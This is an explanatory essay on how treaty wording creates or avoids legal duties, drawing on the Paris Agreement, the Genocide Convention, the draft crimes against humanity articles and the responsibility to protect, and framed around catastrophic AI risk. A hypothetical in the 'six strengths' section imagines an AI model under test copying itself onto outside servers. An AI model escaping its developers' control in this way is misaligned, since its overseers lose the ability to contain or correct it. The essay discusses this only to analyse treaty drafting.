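# Binding and hortatory language in international agreements on catastrophic AI risk

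## How the wording of an international text creates or avoids a duty

International texts on catastrophic AI risk are treaties, declarations and resolutions in which governments set down what they will do, or hope to do, about that risk. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause or enable mass death or comparably grave, lasting harm. The harm might come from misuse, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen; from an accident, such as the failure of a system that runs part of a missile-warning network; or from loss of human control, in which a system pursues ends its operators did not choose and they can no longer stop it. The term does not cover biased hiring software or lost jobs, though these are serious too. An AI system can cause damage outside the country where it was built, so every government has a stake in what the others do.

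A text is *binding* if it creates a duty under international law, so that a state that breaches the duty is legally responsible. It is *hortatory* if it urges conduct without creating a legal duty. Solemn language does not reliably show that a text is binding. A lawyer asks whether the states meant the instrument as a whole to bind them, and then whether each clause places a duty on anyone. Much public argument about international agreements comes from confusing these two questions.

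Even specialists have disagreed about whether the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that nearly 200 governments adopted in December 2015, is binding. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, called it "essentially a statement of good intentions" because it lacked sanctions and did not have to pass through national parliaments. Richard Falk called it voluntary. In *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, Bodansky (2016) answered that the agreement is a treaty and that compliance with its legal duties is not optional, even though many of its clauses create no duty.

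Whether a text creates a legal duty is separate from enforcement. Many international agreements bind their parties but provide little or no means of punishing a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that a treaty provision can also bind the United States internationally without giving anyone a right that an American court would enforce. Conversely, one US statute provides for trade sanctions against countries that undermine an international conservation programme, whether or not they have violated any legal rule.

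### Whether the instrument binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs how states make other treaties. Its Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever title the states give it. States consent to a treaty by ratification or one of its equivalents (acceptance, approval, accession). Ratification in this sense is an act towards other states, but governments usually need their legislature's approval first. Once the treaty is in force, the parties must carry it out in good faith.

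The hard part of the definition is "governed by international law", because two governments can write a very detailed arrangement and intend only a political commitment. Their intention determines whether international law governs it. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for codifying international law, is now working out how to identify that intention. Its drafting committee agreed on five draft conclusions in May 2026, and on 5 June the committee's chair recommended in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) that the full Commission provisionally adopt them. Under these drafts, a statement in the text that it does not bind the participants is "normally sufficient" to show their intention. If they state nothing either way, the reader weighs the other elements as a whole, including the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct.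 The committee postponed listing those elements to a later session.

The word "normally" resulted from a disagreement. Mathias Forteau, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, had first proposed that an express statement by all the parties should settle whether a text is binding. Some members objected that this would let states write a binding text and deny its legal force in a single line. Fife gave the example of a document with one clause denying legal force and another on settling disputes, which suggest opposite conclusions about whether it is binding.

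Negotiators who want to avoid creating a legal duty can follow the US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*. The department advises against using the titles "treaty" and "agreement", the phrase "entry into force", and the verbs "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and recommends "Participants" instead of "Parties". It also suggests stating expressly that the document is not legally binding. It warns that calling a document a "memorandum of understanding" does not ensure that it is non-binding, since the United States has signed memoranda that it considers binding.

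A text drafted in this way may be a political declaration, which governments endorse publicly without intending to be legally bound. Political declarations are a form of soft law, a broader term for written commitments that states intend to guide conduct but do not make legally binding.

Negotiators sometimes want to leave an agreement's legal status unclear. At Durban in 2011, the European Union and a broad coalition wanted the next climate agreement to be a treaty, while India insisted on keeping open the option of a mere conference decision. They settled on a mandate for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Bodansky writes that nobody could say with authority what the last option meant, so both sides could keep their positions. By early 2015, legal experts from the negotiations had quietly converged on a treaty. The drafts all contained final clauses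 on matters such as ratification and entry into force, which make sense only in a treaty.

### What gives a clause its force

A binding instrument can contain clauses that create no obligations. In his second report to the International Law Commission (2025), Forteau set such clauses aside as a separate subject. He mentioned the June 2024 security agreement between the United States and Ukraine, a treaty with an annex that, by its own terms, creates no rights or obligations. In *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani (2016) arranged the Paris Agreement's core provisions along a spectrum from hard obligations to non-obligations, with blurred boundaries between them.

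How binding a clause is depends mostly on its verb. "Shall" in a treaty generally creates a legal duty. "Undertake" also expresses an obligation. Article I of the 1948 Genocide Convention uses it, and the International Court of Justice found in 2007 that the article contains a duty of due diligence, as Schabas recounts in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. "Should" makes a recommendation, and "encourage" makes a weaker one. "May" gives permission. With "recognise" or "acknowledge", the parties only record an opinion.

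The word "will" is ambiguous. Bodansky reads it as a statement of expectation, and some drafters choose it to mark a text as non-binding, but the State Department cautions that for the United States a sentence with "will" may still be binding. No verb can make a clause legally binding if the agreement containing it is not. For example, the "shall" in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a political agreement on climate, created no legal duty.

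It also matters who has to act. "Each Party shall" puts the duty on every state separately, so any one of them can be in breach. "The Parties shall" usually suggests a collective duty, which makes it hard to identify which state is in breach. Context can point the other way. For example, Bodansky reads the plural "Parties shall account" in Article 4.13 of the Paris Agreement as a duty on each state. Some clauses do not specify who must act, such as Article 4.5 of the same agreement, under which "support shall be provided" to developing countries. Naming "the international community" is hardly better, since it is not a party to the agreement and no one can hold it responsible.

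Whether a sentence creates a duty also depends on where it appears. The operative text consists of the numbered articles or paragraphs in which the parties set out what they will do. The preamble, which comes before it, gives reasons and aims and normally creates no duty of its own, though a court can use it to interpret the articles. A sentence can also appear outside the treaty. Under the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement, parties "shall" submit future climate plans nine to twelve months before the relevant conference and, with exceptions for the poorest countries and small islands, "shall" report at least every two years. Bodansky concludes that the timing rule for plans binds once the treaty is in force, because an article of the treaty requires parties to act in accordance with the decision. The two-year rule appears not to bind by itself, because the article on reporting contains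 no such requirement.

Qualifiers are words that let a state decide how far its own duty extends. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015) records a typical one from the Paris Agreement, under which each party "shall, as appropriate, engage in adaptation planning processes". Developed countries must report projected public finance, but only "as available". Such phrases protect decision-making sovereignty, a state's claim to choose its own policy freely in each case. A government that has promised to act "as appropriate" must still consider the matter in good faith, but it makes the first judgement of what is appropriate, and that judgement is often final.

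A clause's precision is separate from its legal force. A binding clause can be so vague that almost any conduct satisfies it, and a non-binding one can specify a number and a date. The parties can also be precise about procedure and leave the substance open. Each party to the Paris Agreement must communicate a "nationally determined contribution", its own plan for cutting emissions, every five years. According to IISD (2015), the duty to communicate the plan is binding, but the plan's content and targets are not.

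Lawyers also distinguish an obligation of result, which a state meets only if it achieves the outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which it meets by making a proper effort even if the harm occurs. Due diligence is the standard for judging that effort, given what the state knew and could do. The International Law Commission is still studying the details of this standard, and its papers for 2026 include a first report on the subject. In Paris, the United States, China and India had all rejected targets that they would be bound to meet, which ruled out a duty to "achieve" the national plans. The European Union therefore asked for a duty to "implement" them, an obligation of conduct. The United States thought this was too close to a duty to achieve them and refused it as well.

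Article 4.2, which the parties adopted instead, combines several of these devices in one sentence. Parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their plans. Despite the "shall", Bodansky finds no duty here on any single state to carry out its plan. The parties must only "pursue" measures. Achieving the objectives is an "aim", a word that negotiators had used in the 1992 climate convention without creating a legal duty. The subject is the plural "Parties", and they aim to achieve the "objectives" of the plans, whatever those may be, rather than the plans' content.

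Finally, someone has to judge whether a state has complied: the state itself, a committee, or a court whose rulings are binding. The Paris Agreement has an expert committee that must work in a manner that is "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the review of national reports must be "respectful of national sovereignty", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. This wording also reflects concern about territorial sovereignty, a state's claim that outsiders may not interfere within its borders. The duty is still legally binding under such mild review, but a government that interprets "as appropriate" in its own favour runs little risk if nobody has the power to contradict it.

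### One duty at six strengths

Suppose a government learns that an AI model being tested by a company on its territory has copied itself onto outside servers, and the government would prefer that other states not find out. How much it may lawfully withhold depends on the wording of the treaty provision it has accepted. The six provisions below are invented, but each is assumed to be part of a treaty in force.

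1. *"Recognising the value of sharing information about dangerous AI incidents,"* (a recital in the preamble). The government can refuse everything. Another state could cite the recital only to help interpret some other article.

2. *"The Parties encourage the sharing of information about dangerous AI incidents, as appropriate."* It can still refuse everything, and need not give a reason. Critics have a line in the operative text to quote, but no particular state has failed to do any particular thing.

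3. *"Each Party should notify all other Parties of a dangerous AI incident within 72 hours."* The government can refuse without breaking the law. It can no longer pretend that nobody expected a notice, because the sentence names the actor, the act and the deadline.

4. *"Each Party shall, as appropriate and subject to its national law, notify the other Parties of dangerous AI incidents."* This is the first legal duty. The government cannot reject the whole idea of notification or decide in bad faith. It can refuse to report this incident, on the ground that disclosure would expose trade secrets or harm national security, and it can take its time.

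5. *"Each Party shall notify all other Parties of any incident listed in Annex A within 72 hours of learning of it."* If the annex covers a model that copies itself out of a test, silence is a breach. The government can still refuse to let anyone look at the company's records, and it can insist that the event was not on the list or that it learned of it only yesterday.

6. *"Each Party shall notify all other Parties of any incident listed in Annex A within 72 hours of learning of it, and shall admit inspectors to the site on request. A panel shall decide any dispute about compliance, and its decision shall bind the Parties."* Nothing is left to refuse within the law, short of leaving the treaty on whatever terms it allows.

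The legal line runs between "should" and "shall", but practical pressure does not always follow it. A minister might find "should notify within 72 hours" harder to ignore than "shall, as appropriate", because everyone can see when 72 hours have passed. The strict versions also leave a gap, because the deadline runs from the moment the government learns of the incident, and a government that never asks its companies anything has nothing to report. A careful drafter would close this gap by adding an obligation of conduct, such as a duty to monitor developers with due diligence. If the states put the sixth sentence in a political declaration, with a line stating that the text creates no legal obligations, a government could normally refuse all of it without breaking international law.

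### A single verb in Paris

On 12 December 2015, the French presidency of the Paris conference gave delegates what it called the final draft. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", while developing countries "should continue enhancing their mitigation efforts". The American delegation would not accept "shall". *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (Lederman, 2015) quotes a briefing that night in which Secretary of State John Kerry recalled thinking, "We cannot do this and we will not do this." The French reportedly warned that other countries, including India, also wanted late changes, and that reopening the text might cause the agreement to fail.

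The closing session of COP 21 started late, and "shall" became "should" in the agreement. The UNFCCC's *Negotiation Updates COP 21/ CMP 11* (2015), the climate convention's own record of the meeting, mentions only "technical corrections" that the secretariat presented orally. According to the BBC's live report (2015), the official at the lectern attributed them to lack of sleep.

The reason for the refusal was how the United States approves international agreements. Under US law, a "treaty" needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president can also make executive agreements, which the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* describes as international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. These still bind the country internationally. Whether a president can use one depends partly on what the text requires. The Obama administration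 wanted only obligations that the president could accept alone: procedural ones, ones that repeated what the Senate had already approved in the 1992 climate convention, and ones that reflected existing US law. A new duty to adopt an economy-wide emissions target was arguably none of these. In Lederman's account, the delegation apparently thought such a duty would need the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses of Congress.

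In October 2015, the State Department told Senator Bob Corker, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking "an agreement in which Parties take on legally binding emissions targets". The president could join the Paris Agreement on his own authority, but if Article 4.4 had said "shall" instead of "should", he would have needed Senate votes that he did not have.

A lawyer also confused whether the agreement was binding with whether a particular clause was. Just Security's *The last-minute “correction” that might have saved the Paris climate accord* (2015), a short companion to Lederman's post, described the Americans as committed to "a nonbinding accord". Lederman corrected this in an update to the longer post, writing that what matters is whether any particular provision imposes the sort of obligation that needs legislative approval, not whether the agreement as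 a whole is in some sense binding.

Concerns about ratification shaped several clauses, the last of which was Article 4.4. Another was the weak sentence in Article 4.2 on carrying out national plans. A third was Article 9.1, under which rich countries "shall" provide finance, but only in continuation of their existing obligations. Werksman, a lawyer with long experience of the climate talks, likewise said in a lecture that the agreement accommodated American domestic politics and a Republican-controlled Senate.

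The "shall" was less clearly a slip than the American account suggests. Kerry maintained that every earlier draft had different wording and that the people responsible admitted the mistake. Bodansky, who had once coordinated climate policy at the State Department, also calls it an error. *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute ‘technical corrections’* (Raman and Chiew, 2015) reports a different account by Gurdial Singh Nijar, who spoke for a group of developing countries. He said the French presidency had read Article 4.4 aloud to his group that morning with "shall" in it. The group wanted rich and poor countries to have legally different duties, so it took the sentence as a partial concession and accepted the text. When the European Union later asked the group to agree to "should", because Congress would not pass "shall", Nijar replied that the Americans ought to raise the matter openly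 from the floor, which they never did.

Both versions can be true. The presidency may have read out a faulty draft in good faith, and the developing countries may have agreed to a deal because of it. The "technical correction" removed a legal duty from developed countries, and with it the difference in legal force that developing countries had bargained for. Some delegations thought that a change of this size meant reopening the negotiations, according to The New Daily (2015), and both Barack Obama and Raúl Castro telephoned the Nicaraguans to get them to back down. Nicaragua's delegate still raised his flag to speak before the adoption, but the chair brought down the gavel without calling on him.

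## The 1948 Genocide Convention and its duty to prevent

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide on 9 December 1948, and, as Schabas notes, it entered into force on 12 January 1951. Its operative text includes a promise to prevent genocide, whereas the Paris delegates of 2015 removed a legal duty by changing one verb. The 1948 delegates spent little time on how far the promise went, and the International Court of Justice worked most of that out in 2007.

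### How the undertaking got into Article I

The General Assembly first dealt with genocide in resolution 96 (I) of December 1946, which affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law (United Nations, 1946). The passages on what governments should do were hortatory, since the resolution "invites" members to pass the necessary laws and "recommends" that they cooperate. A drafting committee then prepared a convention. Article I of its draft declared only that genocide was a crime under international law, in peace as in war. The promise to prevent and punish it was in the preamble.

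In *Amendments to the Draft Convention* (1948), submitted to the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, Belgium proposed moving the promise into a new Article I: "The High Contracting Parties undertake to prevent and punish the crime of genocide". Belgium argued that the existing article merely repeated the principle of 1946 "without making it more effective".

On 5 October, Belgium's delegate, Georges Kaeckenbeeck, complained that the British and Americans were treating the issue as procedural. According to the United Nations summary record, he called it "a real question of substance". Belgium was proposing to replace a purely declaratory statement with a solemn commitment that would have practical effects.

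The next day the Dutch delegate, de Beus, combined the declaration and the promise in one sentence. The parties would "reaffirm that genocide is a crime under international law" and undertake to prevent and punish it "in accordance with the following articles". Abdoh of Iran also wanted the undertaking in Article I, though he thought it had the same purpose as a later article on national legislation.

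Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union preferred to leave the principle to the preamble. Lachs, for Poland, argued that if genocide was already a crime, Article I added nothing, and if it was not, a convention could not make it one for states that never ratified. He pointed out that the older conventions on narcotics and on traffic in women and children kept their general statements in the preamble. Zourek, for Czechoslovakia, thought an Assembly resolution could not make new law but could reaffirm existing law in a way that bound members, especially if adopted unanimously. He worried that a treaty article on the same point might cause difficulties if some states failed to ratify the treaty or later withdrew.

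Sir Hartley Shawcross replied for Britain that Assembly resolutions were not mandatory, so states needed a binding instrument. He considered Article I harmless at worst, accepted the Dutch text, and also wanted states to promise not to commit genocide themselves. Maktos, for the United States, argued that a lawyer trying to prove in court that genocide was a crime would find it harder to rely on a preamble than on an operative article. India's delegate argued that a statement in the preamble could not secure all states' formal recognition of the crime.

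Most of this argument was about whether to declare genocide a crime. Lachs's reasoning has some force on that question, but it does not apply to the undertaking to prevent genocide, which adds something whether or not genocide was already a crime. He and the Soviet delegate objected that another article already covered punishment, but they had no similar argument about prevention. Nobody at the meeting explained what a state would have to do to prevent a genocide.

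The most consequential change attracted hardly any discussion. Federspiel of Denmark suggested deleting "in accordance with the following articles", and de Beus agreed. The record gives no reason for the suggestion. If the words had stayed, a state could have argued that its duty to prevent genocide was limited to what the later articles required, and those mostly concern laws, trials and extradition.

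The committee voted 36 to 8 against deleting Article I and 40 to 8 against moving its contents to the preamble. Belgium was willing to give up its own text for the Dutch one, and the committee adopted the article by 37 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. In the adopted text, the parties "confirm that genocide is a crime under international law", whether in peace or war, "which they undertake to prevent and to punish". The final convention reorders the sentence but keeps the undertaking.

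### What the negotiators cut or weakened

In the Assembly's closing debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1948), Katz-Suchy of Poland argued that states had to act long before the killing started, by banning propaganda against racial, religious and national groups and punishing preparatory acts. The Soviet Union proposed an article under which states would undertake to disband organisations that incited hatred of these groups and provoked genocide. The Assembly rejected it by 31 votes to 10, with 14 abstentions. The convention therefore contains a general duty to prevent genocide but omits one of the few concrete preventive duties that states proposed.

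The negotiators also disagreed about whether a state itself could be responsible for genocide. Britain proposed a sentence making genocide by a state or government a breach of the convention. At the United Nations' *Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1948), on 9 November, Pescatore of Luxembourg defended it by saying that the modern state was a vast machine with divided responsibilities, and that nobody could hope to find everyone responsible for Nazi Germany's anti-Semitic laws. A state could not go to prison, he added, but others could dissolve its criminal police or seize its government's assets.

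Iran and Haiti answered that only individuals commit crimes, and that a government was at fault if it failed to punish the culprits. Fitzmaurice, for Britain, pointed out that a government that had ordered a genocide would not punish people for obeying, and that no international criminal court existed to punish them instead.

The committee rejected the British sentence by 24 votes to 22. Several delegates who voted against it said that they accepted the idea or thought the text already contained it, so the vote does not show that the committee decided states may commit genocide. Abdoh objected to the drafting, and the Turkish and Brazilian delegates called the addition superfluous. Kaeckenbeeck had noticed that the opponents seemed to be the states that did not want the International Court of Justice to rule on genocide.

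The article on the International Court of Justice restored part of what Britain and Belgium had lost. In the United Nations' *Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1948), Fitzmaurice assured delegates that the two countries meant "civil responsibility, not criminal responsibility". Article IX of the convention accordingly lets a party bring a dispute to the Court, including one about a state's responsibility for genocide. The Soviet Union maintained to the end that every party directly concerned must consent before a dispute could go there. Alfaro of Panama suggested that states that objected could enter reservations, which are declarations made on joining a treaty that exclude or modify some of its provisions.

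States found an international criminal court harder to accept. Venezuela had warned at the start of October that the proposal would cause serious differences of opinion, and thought that states should bring their own laws into line instead. The Soviet Union argued that trial by an international court would interfere with national sovereignty. Belgium, which had done so much for the duty to prevent, asked in the same paper for the tribunal to be deleted, noting "No such tribunal exists". The committee deleted it. Egypt's delegate recalled in a later United Nations record that several delegations had given as their reason that the court did not exist.

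By the end of November the tribunal was back in a weaker form. Under the United Nations' *Text of article VI as adopted by the Sixth Committee* (1948), the courts of the territory where the crime took place would try the accused, or an international tribunal could do so for states "which shall have accepted" its jurisdiction. Brazil had considered the idea vague and idealistic, but came to support it because acceptance was optional. Poland's delegate, Katz-Suchy, still objected that the clause might amount to intervention in states' internal affairs and "a violation of their sovereignty", and that governments would take on obligations without knowing their scope. A Soviet motion to strike the clause failed by 39 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions.

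Positions on the role of United Nations organs did not divide neatly between supporters and opponents of sovereignty. Belgium and Britain wanted to remove the draft article on those organs, and won by 21 votes to 18. Belgium argued that a convention should not permit in different words what the Charter already permitted. The Soviet Union, though protective of national courts, wanted cases to go to the Security Council, where it had a veto. France supported a joint text, to which Iran added the General Assembly. The United Nations' *Hundred and Second Meeting* (1948) records that Morozov, the Soviet delegate, withdrew his agreement to the Iranian addition, arguing that the Charter gave such measures to the Council alone. Australia complained that some delegations had voted to delete the old article on the understanding that this would help the replacement pass.

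An article on the subject was eventually restored as Article VIII. Under it, any party "may call upon" the competent United Nations organs to take such action as they consider appropriate to prevent and suppress genocide, so the organs are free to do nothing.

Domestic constitutional concerns also had an effect, as they would in 2015. Britain abstained in committee, then voted for the convention in the Assembly once its lawyers thought that existing British criminal law probably covered most of the offences. Fitzmaurice added that the vote did not commit his government to any detailed change in the law. He also defended a clause that let colonial powers decide whether to extend the convention to their territories, arguing that local legislatures might have to act first. Katz-Suchy replied that colonial peoples were among those who most needed protection. The Soviet attempt to make the convention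 apply automatically to these territories failed by 23 votes to 19, with 14 abstentions. A separate resolution only recommended extending it.

The Assembly then approved the convention by 56 votes to none. The Assembly's president, H. V. Evatt, said that when individual states had intervened abroad to save human groups, others had often accused them of having other aims. He predicted that such action would in future take place on behalf of the United Nations.

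### The Court reads "undertake"

Bosnia and Herzegovina took Yugoslavia to the International Court of Justice in 1993, during the Bosnian war. In July 1995, while the case was pending, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica, which the Security Council had declared a safe area. The Court gave its judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* on 26 February 2007, with Serbia as the respondent.

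The Court had to decide whether Article I imposes a duty of its own or only introduces the articles after it. The judges began with the ordinary meaning of "undertake", which is to give a formal promise, to bind oneself, or to accept an obligation. Treaties regularly use the word to set out what the parties must do. The Court concluded that the undertaking in Article I "is not merely hortatory or purposive".

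The judges then looked for confirmation in two changes made during the drafting in 1948. The undertaking was moved from the preamble to the first article, and the phrase "in accordance with the following articles" was removed, a deletion Federspiel had made without explanation. Both changes, which the judges relied on against Serbia, indicated that Article I creates duties beyond those in the rest of the convention.

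The Court also held that the convention forbids states to commit genocide, although no article expressly says so. It reasoned that it would be paradoxical if a state had to stop people under its influence from committing genocide but could commit it through its own officials. Some judges disagreed, and the defeat of the British sentence gives their view some support. The explanations of vote, however, favor the Court's reading. Brazil and Turkey had found the sentence superfluous, and Fitzmaurice had said that Article I already implied the prohibition but wanted it in writing because he expected people to argue about it.

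### What a state must do to prevent genocide

The duty to prevent is an obligation of conduct. Each state must use all means reasonably available to it, and is responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures that were within its power and might have helped prevent genocide. The Court called due diligence critically important and said a judge must assess it on the facts of each case.

How much a state must do depends above all on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide or already committing it. That capacity depends partly on distance and on the strength of political and other links. A neighbour that pays and supplies an armed group must do much more than a country on another continent that has never dealt with it. The law also limits what a state may do, so the duty does not authorise invasion. Governments had already declined to accept a legal duty to intervene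 at the 2005 World Summit.

A state cannot excuse itself by showing that its best efforts would have failed. This is hard to prove, and several states acting together might have achieved what one could not. If the excuse were allowed, every state could use it, and none would be responsible for failing to act.

The duty to act begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. The words "should normally have learned" close the gap in the invented 72-hour clause discussed earlier, since ignorance is no defence if a reasonably attentive government would have known. However, a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place, so a government that ignores an obvious danger has not breached it if no genocide follows.

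### What Serbia owed, and what it paid

The Court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica, conspired in it or been complicit in it. Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the killings or supplied aid knowing that the perpetrators intended genocide. Failure to prevent is easier to establish than complicity, which requires positive help. A state can violate the duty to prevent by doing nothing when it is aware of a serious danger of genocide.

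The Court found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Yugoslavia's close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs gave it more influence over them than any other party to the convention had. In 1993 the Court had ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Even if the leaders in Belgrade did not know the plan for Srebrenica, they could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once Bosnian Serb forces moved to occupy the town. Serbia had not shown that they took any initiative to prevent what happened.

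Although the Court found that Serbia had broken the convention, it awarded Bosnia no compensation. An award would have required proof, with a sufficient degree of certainty, that the genocide would have been averted if Yugoslavia had done its duty, and Bosnia could not supply this. The Court instead treated its declaration of the breach as appropriate satisfaction. It also ordered Serbia to hand over people accused of genocide to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, having found that Serbia had failed to do so with Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander. Serbia arrested and transferred him in 2011.

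A claimant can prove a breach without showing that prevention would have worked, but must show something close to that to obtain compensation. This will often be impossible when many causes contribute to a catastrophe. A treaty meant to compensate victims would need its own rule on causation.

The Court said that the content of a duty to prevent varies with each treaty's wording, and that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention. If states "undertake to prevent" a catastrophe in an AI treaty, the judgment would be a helpful precedent for the meaning of "undertake", but the drafters would still have to specify what states must watch for and how much effort they owe.

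### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

Bosnia sued over killings on its own territory. In November 2019 The Gambia, a West African state that had suffered no direct injury, brought a case against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It accused Myanmar of committing genocide and failing to prevent and punish it. In its pleading, The Gambia (2021) set out four preliminary objections from Myanmar. One was that the real applicant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which, as an international organisation, could not bring such a case. Another was that an uninjured party had no right to sue.

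The Court rejected all four of Myanmar's objections in July 2022. Every party to the convention has a common interest in seeing the others comply, so any of them may complain of a breach, even if it was not injured itself and the victims belong to the accused state's own population. The Court heard the parties on the merits in January 2026, more than six years after the application.

### The draft convention on crimes against humanity

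Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement and torture committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Genocide is so difficult to prove because it requires an intention to destroy a group, which crimes against humanity do not. There is no global treaty devoted to crimes against humanity that requires states to prevent them. The International Law Commission completed draft articles for such a treaty in 2019, and took much of its approach to prevention from the Genocide Convention and the 2007 judgment.

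Under draft Article 3, each state "undertakes to prevent and to punish" these crimes. The article also expressly obliges states not to engage in them, which is the kind of promise that Britain failed to get in 1948. Draft Article 4 specifies what the duty to prevent requires, which the Genocide Convention does not. States are to prevent the crimes through "effective legislative, administrative, judicial or other appropriate preventive measures" in territory under their jurisdiction, and through cooperation with other states and international organisations.

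The word "appropriate" leaves each government some choice of means. "Effective" limits that choice, since the Commission explains that a state should keep its measures under review and improve them if they prove deficient. Article 4 also requires prevention to be "in conformity with international law", which, according to the Commission's commentary, includes the Charter's rules on the use of force.

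That phrase has not removed the concern about sovereignty. When governments discussed the draft in the Sixth Committee in 2023 and 2024, some feared that a general duty to prevent could become a pretext for interference in their internal affairs. Some also found "other appropriate preventive measures" too imprecise. Katz-Suchy had similarly objected that states would not know what they were accepting with the international tribunal. The vagueness is a problem for a government trying to comply, but a closed list would let a state take every listed measure and still ignore a danger that the drafters had not foreseen.

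The draft would let a state take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice, but it would also let each state declare that it did not accept this procedure. If Serbia had been able to rely on such a declaration, the Court could not have ruled on its failure to prevent the killings at Srebrenica.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposed convention on crimes against humanity, with sessions in 2028 and 2029. A preparatory committee met in January 2026 and is scheduled to meet again in 2027. As of late 2026, governments can still amend the draft articles, and the duty to prevent in them does not bind any state.

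## The responsibility to protect at the 2005 World Summit

The responsibility to protect (R2P) is a commitment on mass atrocities that heads of state and government made at the United Nations in September 2005. Each state is to protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states are to help it do so and, if it fails, are "prepared" to act together through the Security Council. The commitment covers some of the same ground as the Genocide Convention, which is a treaty, but the leaders made it in a General Assembly resolution, which is a political declaration.

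The negotiators left unusually good evidence of how they chose the words. The August 2005 draft survives, as does a letter in which the American ambassador explained what he wanted changed and why.

### From a commission to a summit

In the 1990s the UN's members failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda and the massacre at Srebrenica. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation. Supporters called this humanitarian intervention, meaning the use of force in another country to save people there. Many developing countries thought it gave powerful states a licence to attack weak ones. In 2000 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked how the world should respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty.

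Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to answer him. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, co-chaired it with the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. In *The Birth of R2P*, Evans (2026) recalls startling his colleagues by proposing the phrase "the responsibility to protect" at the first meeting, before they had discussed their recommendations. He wanted to escape the unproductive argument over a "right to intervene".

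The commissioners reported at the end of 2001. They stressed prevention and listed ways to respond short of war, such as sanctions, diplomatic isolation and the threat of prosecution. Military force needed the Security Council's endorsement to be lawful. It also had to pass several tests to be legitimate, including being a last resort, being proportionate and doing more good than harm.

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto its decisions. The commissioners nearly failed to agree on what should happen if a veto blocked action that most of the world thought justified. Lee Hamilton, a former US congressman, held out until the last hour of the last meeting. He and Evans settled on a warning that the UN's credibility would suffer if the Council refused to act and a coalition then intervened successfully and met all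 the tests. The warning did not settle whether such an intervention would be legal.

Annan kept the idea under discussion by appointing a panel on global threats in 2003, with Evans among its members. In 2004 the panel endorsed an "emerging norm" of collective responsibility. China's member was Qian Qichen, a former foreign minister. Officials from his old ministry repeatedly touched his sleeve to convey their alarm, but he stayed silent, and the others took his silence as assent. Evans is still not sure whether Qian had made a decision or was not paying attention.

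The 2005 summit was meant to review progress on development goals. According to Pollentine (2012), in *Constructing the Responsibility to Protect*, it grew into a negotiation over almost every aspect of the UN's work. Jean Ping of Gabon, the General Assembly's president, issued successive drafts in June, July and August. Global Policy Forum's *Previous Versions of the Millenium+5 Outcome Document* records that on 25 August the United States proposed either more than 400 changes to the 38-page document or a three-page statement to replace it. Evans puts the number of amendments at about 700. A core group of 32 countries then took over the drafting and produced new versions on 6 and 12 September. The leaders approved the final text a few days later.

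### One paragraph in three versions

Ping's *Revised draft outcome document of the High-level Plenary Meeting* (2005) put the whole commitment in paragraph 118. On 30 August, John Bolton, the US Representative to the United Nations (2005), sent the other delegations a letter with an edited version of the paragraph. The UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) split the commitment into paragraphs 138 and 139.

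| Subject | August draft | Bolton's edits | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own role | Protection "lies first and foremost with each individual State" | Each state "is responsible for the protection of its populations" | Each state "has the responsibility to protect its populations" |
| Crimes covered | Four | Four, and "other large-scale atrocities" | Four |
| Incitement to the crimes | Included | Deleted | Included |
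| Peaceful action by other states | They have "the obligation" to use peaceful means | "moral responsibility" | "the responsibility" |
| Action through the Security Council | "we recognize our shared responsibility" | "we stand ready" | "we are prepared" |
| How the Council decides | No wording | No wording | "on a case-by-case basis" |
| Work with regional organisations | Unqualified | "as appropriate" | "as appropriate" |
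| When collective action may follow | A government is "unwilling or unable" to protect people | Unchanged | A government is "manifestly failing" to protect them |

Bolton accepted that other countries had a responsibility to act "in a more general and moral sense", but he wanted to avoid any suggestion that they inherited the responsibility of the state where the crimes took place. He denied that the UN, the Council or any individual state had an obligation under international law to intervene. He wanted the text to drop the word "obligation" and to call the responsibility moral. The negotiators did only the first, so the final text leaves open what sort of responsibility it is.

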